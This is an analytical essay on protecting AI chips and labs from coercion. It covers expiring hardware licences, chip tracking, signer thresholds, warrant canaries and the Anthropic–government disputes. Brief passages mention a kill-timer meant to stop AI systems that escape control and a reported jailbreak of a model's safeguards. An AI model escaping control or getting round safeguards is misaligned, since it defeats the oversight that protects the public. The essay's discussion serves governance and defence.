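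1. A regulator writes a licence, a small file that names one chip and gives a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
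3. The chip records the serial number in memory that is hard to alter, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts working.
4. The allowance falls with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, would use that up in just under a week.

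Petrie thought that a regulator and a manufacturer could have this working within a year, because Nvidia's H100 chip already seemed to have the necessary security features. People with the right equipment could still physically tamper with a chip, but doing so reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult. The lock is therefore a good defence against a smuggler who wants to train a large model, but a weaker one against a thief who needs only two 80-gigabyte chips to run the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples.

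*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sturdier design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, developed for the British research agency ARIA. It seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the chip. The second processor would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months.

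A flexHEG could require a current licence only for computations above a certain size, so a chip with an expired licence could still run smaller ones. It could also encrypt a model so that only particular chips can open it. Nobody has yet built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends working on offline licensing in parallel.

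### Tracking has come first

Governments and chipmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one.

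The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed ways to comply, including regular audits and "pings" to a trusted server. A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Neither audits nor pings would stop a chip from working.

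On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the chips' locations. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. When Nvidia first described its fleet software, it said the program could only read data from the chips and could not change how they worked. A captor could therefore keep using a tracked chip for as long as he held the building, although the police would know his location.

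### Seizing a data centre

Export regulators worry about the person who has the chips, so these designs assume that whoever holds the hardware may be hostile. The same assumption suits a data centre that a coercer has taken over. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules, so an AI company, rather than a regulator, could license its own chips and keep its signers far from them.

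Expiring licences deter a coercer by reducing what he can gain from seizing a data centre. Suppose each licence lasts a week and every chip stores one spare. A coercer who seizes the data centre at a random moment can run it for seven to fourteen days, or ten and a half on average. If using the system is worth 100 a year to him and the value builds up evenly, he can expect to gain about 3, so a raid that costs him 10 isn't worthwhile. With renewal every three months and no spare, he would have about 45 days on average, worth 12.5, and the raid would be worthwhile.

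If he moves the chips by lorry instead, he has to unplug them. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, so he would have only the spare licences.

A flexHEG lets the company shorten the renewal interval when it hears of a threat. But the new interval arrives in an update, and a captor who already controls the building won't install it, so the company has to make the change before he gets there.

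This protection does little against a coercer who needs the system for only one afternoon, perhaps to attack a bank. It also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights and running them on unlicensed chips, unless the company has encrypted the model so that it can be decrypted only on the company's hardware.

Automatic renewal could undo the protection. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the reporting and licence handling, which makes sense for a regulator with thousands of honest customers. But a server that issues a new licence every Monday will keep doing so while armed men are coercing the operators. To deter coercion, someone outside the building must approve each renewal and have recent reason to believe that the staff are free. An operator could use a duress signal to tell that person to stop signing. An online forum post proposes a different timer, which would cut a data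 centre's power unless a person kept resetting it, but it is meant to stop AI systems that escape control, not human coercers.

### The people who sign

Once the chips need licences, a coercer who wants more time will go after whoever signs them. If there is only one signer and he gets that person's secret key, he can license every chip he has seized indefinitely. Replacing the key won't stop him from licensing those chips, because they check licences against a public key in their firmware, which he won't update.

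Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. With nine signers, a coercer would have to force six to sign, while a saboteur could block renewal by silencing four. A company could require fewer signatures for a routine weekly renewal, say three, and six for a longer licence or a change of rules. A saboteur would then have to silence seven signers to block the weekly renewal. A coercer could get a week's licence by forcing three, but would have to do it again every week without any of the other six finding out.

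None of this protects against someone who can change the firmware. Petrie points out that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's signing key or persuade an employee to add a backdoor. Chips would then accept firmware that skipped the licence check, even with nine careful signers. The people who control a chipmaker's signing keys therefore need as much protection as the licence signers. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that on 3 December senators questioned Huang about his relationship with an executive who American officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. This is a suspicion, and nobody alleges coercion.

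Governments could sign the renewals instead. A coercer would find it harder to threaten three governments than three engineers, but a government can withhold its signature as a matter of policy. If three governments must all sign, any one of them can stop the other two's chips by doing nothing. If two signatures are enough, two governments can still shut down the third's chips. That may be acceptable under a treaty that all three want and that is meant to let them stop each other. But a company that only wants to protect its engineers from kidnapping would become permanently dependent on foreign politics to avoid a rare danger.

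In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to an announcement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips have any such feature. If a suspected shutdown mechanism already causes this much distrust, a country is unlikely to buy chips that openly depend on a rival's signature unless it gets a signature of its own.

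### How long should a licence last?

Short licences give a captor less time before the chips lock, but they also leave less time to repair a failure at the signing service. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain its chips. A scheme for data-centre chips might not affect those machines, but a hospital that uses an online AI service to read its scans could lose that service when the licences ran out.

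Suppose the signing service fails twice a year, and the chance that a failure lasts longer than T days is 1/(2T). Half the failures then last more than a day, and one in fourteen lasts more than a week. Chips that renew a T-day licence every day have nearly T days left when a failure starts, so they stop only if it lasts longer than that. This happens about 1/T times a year, or about once every seven years with seven-day licences.

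A captor who takes over the data centre also gets T days. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of this each year, and each day of his use does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 50 × T, or 0.5T. If a stoppage does H units of harm however long it lasts, the total expected harm in a year is

H/T + 0.5T.

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which makes the best licence length the square root of 2H.

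| Licence length | Yearly harm if a stoppage costs 10 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10.5 | 100.5 | 1,000.5 |
| 7 days | 4.9 | 17.8 | 146 |
| 14 days | 7.7 | 14.1 | 78 |
| 30 days | 15.3 | 18.3 | 48 |
| 90 days | 45.1 | 46.1 | 56 |

If a stoppage also shuts down hospitals and the loss is 1,000, the best licence length is about 45 days, which is a long time to leave a captor in charge. If only very large computations need a licence and the loss from a stoppage is 10, the best length is between four and five days. Exempting smaller computations therefore protects ordinary users and makes the lock more useful against a coercer, although he can also run any job small enough to be exempt.

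All of these figures are invented, and the 1 percent is probably much too high, since nobody is publicly known to have seized an AI data centre. If the chance is a hundred times smaller, the best licence length when a stoppage costs 100 rises from 14 days to 141. The danger of coercion alone therefore doesn't currently justify weekly licences for most chips. It might justify them for the few clusters that hold a company's strongest unreleased model, where a stoppage would inconvenience only the company's own researchers.

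The hardware may also limit how short a licence can be. In Petrie's design, each used licence leaves a permanent mark in the chip, and a chip may have room for only tens or hundreds of marks. With room for 100, a chip that has to last five years can't use licences shorter than about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip can send the signer a new random number each time it starts and accept only an answer signed for that number. Old answers then don't work, so the chip doesn't need to record which ones it has used. But it also can't start without the signer, so a power cut while the signing service was down would keep the chip from restarting until the service returned.

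### False clocks and emergency overrides

A switch that relies on dates fails if an attacker can feed it the wrong date. According to naehrdine, a false time from the internet or a mobile network probably wouldn't affect the iPhone's timer. Petrie's chip doesn't need the date because it counts clock cycles. Slowing its clock would make the licence last longer but wouldn't allow any more computing.

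An attacker could still tamper with the wires that carry the clock signal so that the chip misses some cycles. Petrie proposes comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. Because a licence measured in cycles doesn't expire while unused, someone could also quietly collect licences for a year before a raid. The signer can prevent this by refusing to issue new licences until the chip proves it has used the old ones.

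After a lockout first cuts off a hospital service, people will call for an emergency override. Nvidia argues against such features by citing the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to get the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that any built-in shutdown would likewise create a single point of failure. This objection is strong against a secret command that turns chips off, but weaker against licences that need renewal. An attacker who breaks into a remote shutdown system can stop every chip at once, but one who disables a licensing service has to keep it down until the licences run out, which gives the owners time to notice and repair it.

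Nvidia's objection applies fully to a master code that restarts every chip, since a coercer would need only that code. If a smaller override let staff on site extend a licence once by two days, a captor could force them to use it, so a seven-day licence would give him nine days, the same as a nine-day licence. An override helps hospitals more than captors only if someone outside the building, who can find out why the renewal failed, decides whether to use it.

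## Government pressure on AI companies, and warrant canaries

An outside approver can refuse to renew a data centre's licences while armed men hold the building. Refusing her own government is harder, because it can send her a lawful order and forbid her to mention it. American internet companies have dealt with such orders for years, and some responded with a simple disclosure switch called a warrant canary.

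The best-known orders are *national security letters*, with which the FBI demands customer records from phone, internet and financial companies without a judge's approval. A letter to an email provider can obtain the addresses a customer wrote to, but not the contents of the emails. Many letters come with a gag order that forbids the company to say it received one. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler 2014) reports that the FBI sent more than 15,000 letters about US citizens and residents in 2012. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, brought the first known court challenge to a letter in 2004 and could not reveal his name until 2010.

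A *warrant canary* is a regularly published statement that a company has received no such order. The gag applies only once an order arrives, so until then the company can say it has received none. When an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. The name refers to the canaries in coal mines, which sickened from carbon monoxide before the miners did. *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists several examples, including a sign that reads "THE FBI HAS NOT BEEN HERE".

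A warrant canary is a check-in switch. Each publication is a check-in, the next due date is the deadline, and a missing statement is the disclosure. The company doesn't need a custodian or a key, so an agency has nothing to seize beforehand. The canary reveals only one fact, much like a notice that a key-holder may be under duress. It probably deters very little, because the agency still gets its records when the canary disappears and loses only some secrecy. In the deterrence condition, the agency's expected gain is V − qD − C. With V at 100, C at 10 and D at 20, it gains 70 even if the canary is certain to disappear (q = 1).

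### Reading a missing sentence

Apple used to state that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the American government's bulk collection of phone records. In September 2014 its new report left out that statement, and a journalist at GigaOm suggested that Apple might have received such an order. Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014) reported that the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian objected, because Apple still said elsewhere that it had received no orders for bulk data. MTLR's *Apple’s Canary Fails to Chirp* offers another explanation, that Apple had switched to a reporting format the government had approved that January, in which companies give the number of secret requests only within a wide band that starts at zero. Wexler thought the change of format had probably caused a false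 alarm.

Reddit's canary was clearer. In January 2015 the discussion site stated that it had never received a national security letter, an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), or any other classified request for user information. The next annual report omitted this statement. According to Fortune (2016), when users asked about it, chief executive Steve Huffman replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, treated it as settled that Reddit had received a letter, but did not know what anyone should do about it. The letter might concern one user or millions, and nobody outside knew whether Reddit was fighting it. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* accepts that users had little reason to leave Reddit, but argues that the canary was still worthwhile because it got people asking about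 secret requests at all.

In 2018 the warrant canary of SpiderOak, an encrypted storage company, disappeared. SpiderOak then said the canary had only changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that changing a canary is equivalent to removing it, so SpiderOak had either received a national security letter and was pretending otherwise, or had misunderstood how canaries work.

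Canary Watch, a project that EFF ran with four partners, monitored canaries for about a year. Its list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 before the project closed in 2016. EFF found that companies updated canaries weeks late, moved them to new addresses, reworded them slightly, or took them down and later put them back unchanged. Pinterest made one of the more informative changes when it went from reporting zero national security requests to reporting the band "0-249". A company that has received no requests doesn't have to use the bands, so the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received at least one. EFF still concluded that nobody outside a company could be certain what a change to its canary meant.

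These lapses can make a missing canary weak evidence of a secret order. Suppose that each year 5 percent of companies with a canary receive a secret order and take the canary down, while 20 percent of the others let theirs lapse through carelessness. Of every 100 companies, 5 lose their canary because of an order and 19 through carelessness, so a missing canary means an order only about one time in five. If just 1 percent of the others let theirs lapse, it would mean an order about five times in six. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that a canary is useful only if the company publishes the same words in the same place on the same day every time.

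US rules also limit what a company can say in a canary after it receives its first order. According to Just Security, a company that has received any kind of national security request may not state that it hasn't received some other kind. After a single national security letter, Reddit couldn't have kept saying that it had received no FISA orders. A large AI company may well have already received a secret request for somebody's chat records, and if so it could no longer publish a useful canary about user data. A demand for model weights is different, and it isn't clear whether the rule would cover it.

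### Can a government make a company lie?

A government could use a court order to make a company keep publishing its canary, which is suppression by forced check-in.

EFF argues that the First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. A court ruled, for example, that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes let the government require statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packets, but those statements had to be true. EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld a forced falsehood, though it also knew of none in which a court had upheld a warrant canary.

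Wexler expects courts to apply their strictest test to an order to keep publishing a false canary, under which the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. The government already lets companies report requests in bands, so it would have to explain why a lie is necessary. It could answer that moving from zero to a band reveals that a company has received a request, which is what it wants to hide. Wexler also points out that the question would hardly matter if courts struck down the gags themselves. Apple and Reddit didn't test the question, because neither kept publishing the old statement. Schneier was much less hopeful and called canaries a "high-school trick" that judges would see through.

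EFF advises companies to go to court before dropping a canary, and to leave a few months between the end of the period a report covers and its publication so that a judge has time to rule. This gap delays the warning to readers. If a company reports on each half-year three months after it ends, readers learn of an order three to nine months after it arrives.

Australia avoided the question of whether companies can be forced to lie about certain warrants and authorisations by banning true statements about them too. Under a 2015 law still in force in June 2026, it is an offence to disclose whether or not a *journalist information warrant* exists (Australian Government 2026). Such a warrant lets agencies use phone and internet data to identify a journalist's source. The law also bans such disclosures about the more ordinary authorisations that agencies use to obtain customer data, and in each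 case the penalty is up to two years in prison. An Australian phone company would therefore break the law by truthfully announcing that it had received no such authorisation.

Harvard JOLT's *Australian Parliament Passes Data Retention Law Requiring Storage of User Metadata* concludes that the law essentially prohibits warrant canaries. That seems right for these warrants and authorisations, but the offences don't cover every secret demand a government might make. They don't mention orders to hand over a model, though another government could easily copy the wording and add such orders.

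Wexler expected companies to move from written statements to automatic alerts, which she calls "disclosure by design". One of her examples is a tripwire that notifies users whenever anyone opens their data. If the company removes the tripwire to comply with an order, an outside service that regularly tests it will detect the removal. The equivalent for an AI company might be an outside tester who asks a model the same few hundred questions every week and reports any change in what it refuses. But developers often change their models for ordinary reasons, so false alarms would be common. The tester would also miss a version that only the government receives.

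### Two disputes that everyone could see

Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to the American government's classified networks since June 2024. In early 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

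Anthropic said the department gave it until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or the department would either expel it from the defence supply chain or force it to provide unlimited use of Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards national defence. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to buy and the second that it was too important to do without. Anthropic publicly refused, and that day Hegseth announced on X that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. It was the first known use of the designation against an American company, and President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, PBS reported. By then Claude was embedded in classified systems, including some the military was using in the Iran war.

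The formal letter arrived on 4 March. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them. Anthropic also sued. In August a federal judge in California called the supply chain risk designation illegal and baseless and found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the government had made a parallel designation under a second statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that defence contractors must therefore still comply with the second designation.

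Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had signed the formal determination four days after announcing its result, which they called "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

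The second dispute ended within weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Amazon then told officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, and took both models offline for everyone until 1 July.

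The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this was the first known use of export controls of this kind, and that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

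### Pressure that a canary would miss

A canary would have given the public almost no new information in either dispute. Hegseth announced the designation himself, and Anthropic responded the same day. In June the company published a statement on the evening it withdrew the models. With a canary on EFF's schedule, the public would have learned of the June order in late September at the earliest, long after the models were available again.

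A warrant canary wouldn't have revealed the earlier negotiations either. They went on for months, but as far as is known no gag order prevented Anthropic from discussing them, and a canary covers only what a company is forbidden to disclose.

The current arrangements for testing models are less open. A June executive order created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites recent reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access and constant consultation whether or not any rule requires it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

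A canary could help if the government began issuing formal secret orders, for example to delay a model's release or supply a version without restrictions. The company would have to publish the canary before the first such order and word it carefully, perhaps as "no government has secretly required us to change a model". But if an official phones to say that the government would appreciate a delay, that isn't an order, so the company can comply, say nothing and keep publishing a canary that is literally true.

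### Does coercing a lab destroy what the coercer wants?

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, argues that AI companies already have built-in protection against government seizure. A government that seizes a steel mill gets a working steel mill, but a lab depends on its researchers' *tacit knowledge*, meaning what they know how to do but haven't written down, and on their willingness to work very long hours. Those researchers can leave whenever they like, and many are already rich.

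The essay imagines a government that keeps raising its demands on one lab.

1. It forces the lab to let it use an existing model on its own terms. The lab suffers little, because within three months that model is no longer among the best.
2. It gets the newest model, but the model itself refuses some military and surveillance tasks.
3. It compels the lab to train a version without the refusals. Staff work more slowly and more defensively, and the job takes twice as long as usual.
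4. Three or four important researchers resign within a month. Managers reorganise teams, investors worry, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.
5. The government rescues the lab in exchange for board seats and more oversight, which slow it further. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

The essay's best real-world evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still hadn't caught up with the top labs when jhallard was writing. That suggests money alone can't quickly rebuild a team that has broken up. The rest is a thought experiment, as jhallard acknowledges, and people who work at labs have an interest in governments believing it. Still, the Cairo Review makes a similar argument about China, where the government could take over a lab far more easily. Official policy there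 stresses attracting talent and supporting private firms, which the Cairo Review takes as a sign that Beijing knows a seized lab might lose its best people.

The argument is much weaker against a government that wants only the current model. Suppose that using a lab's models on the lab's terms is worth 30 to a government in each of the next three years. Forcing the lab to drop its terms would make them worth 40 this year, but only 15 next year and 5 the year after, as staff leave. Over three years, cooperation is worth 90 and coercion 60. A government that is fighting a war and cares only about this year will coerce, because 40 is more than 30. If it has the weights, it may not need the lab's staff to remove the model's refusals.

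A foreign intelligence service that forces an engineer to copy the weights has even less to fear from resignations, because the copy will work just as well if her whole team quits the next day.

The Pentagon had an urgent use for Claude, but it chose to phase the product out over six months. Fear of losing Anthropic's researchers may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that the Pentagon had another supplier, since it announced a deal with OpenAI on the day of the designation. A rival reduces V, because a coercer gains only the difference between this model and the next best. Having rivals therefore protects a company from coercion by its own government, though it also makes the company easier to punish.

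Governments can also pressure staff directly. The essay notes that many researchers are on visas, which officials can speed up or hold back. In June a single order shut Anthropic's non-American employees out of the company's newest models.

Over time, labs may also need fewer people. The essay contrasts a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives supervise largely automated research. A government could more easily control the second by replacing the board or threatening executives with personal liability, so a patient one might wait for labs to automate. A kidnapper would also find the second lab easier to coerce, because only 15 people run it.

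### A switch can't read a warrant

A switch that triggers when its holder stops checking in will do so whether kidnappers or police have taken her. Snowden described the trigger for his own switch as being jailed or murdered. If an AI company's lockout blocks new commands whenever its controllers stop signing, a judge who jails them for contempt will trigger it, as will a regulator who orders them to stay away from the system.

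EFF says that publishing a canary isn't obstruction of justice, because the purpose is to inform the public about surveillance and not to harm a court's work. A switch that destroys a key or publishes a model when officials arrive is hard to defend that way, since its purpose is to deter officials from enforcing the order. A prosecutor could also use the holder's announcement of the switch as evidence of intent. A holder who says that the switch is only for kidnappers would have to explain why it also fires when the police arrest her. The June order adds another problem, because a switch that published the weights of Fable 5 while the order was in force would have made them available to any foreign national with an internet connection.

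Ladar Levison, who ran the secure email service Lavabit, used something like a lockout against the government. After receiving secret orders for customer records, he shut down his servers and posted a message saying that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists soon guessed the reason. Levison had alerted the public without openly breaking the gag, but he lost his business, and a court held him in contempt for delaying compliance with the orders.

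The appeals court's September ruling creates a further risk for companies that sell to the American government. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the military needed. A lockout that stops a military system from accepting commands when someone at the company misses a check-in is a clearer example of that danger than anything Anthropic did. Under this reading, the lockout's protective purpose would be no defence.

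Companies have good reasons to resist some government demands, since officials sometimes break the law. A judge found that the first designation was unlawful retaliation, and inspectors at the Department of Justice documented extensive misuse of national security letters between 2003 and 2006. The former officials warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a similar concern about export controls, which a government can use for safety or to discipline a company that won't cooperate.

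But nobody elected the people who run AI companies, and their firms make more money by releasing models quickly. If a model is dangerous, the public needs someone with the power to stop it, and a company that could punish every order to do so would be answerable to no one. Amodei himself had argued earlier in June, according to Axios, that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments find unacceptable risks. A company can hardly ask for the government to have that power and also set up a device to deter its use.

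The stronger position seems to be that a company may refuse openly, publish what it legally can and go to court, but shouldn't automate punishment for coercion. Anthropic did all three in the spring, and it kept its exceptions and part of its legal case, though it lost the Pentagon as a customer. It could do this because it had independent courts to turn to. A company in a country without them has a better moral case for a switch, but its staff would face much worse treatment once the switch fired.

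If a company still wants protection against kidnappers, a missed check-in can alert its lawyers as well as its security staff. If police have detained the person who missed the check-in, a lawyer can find her, read the government's order and challenge it.
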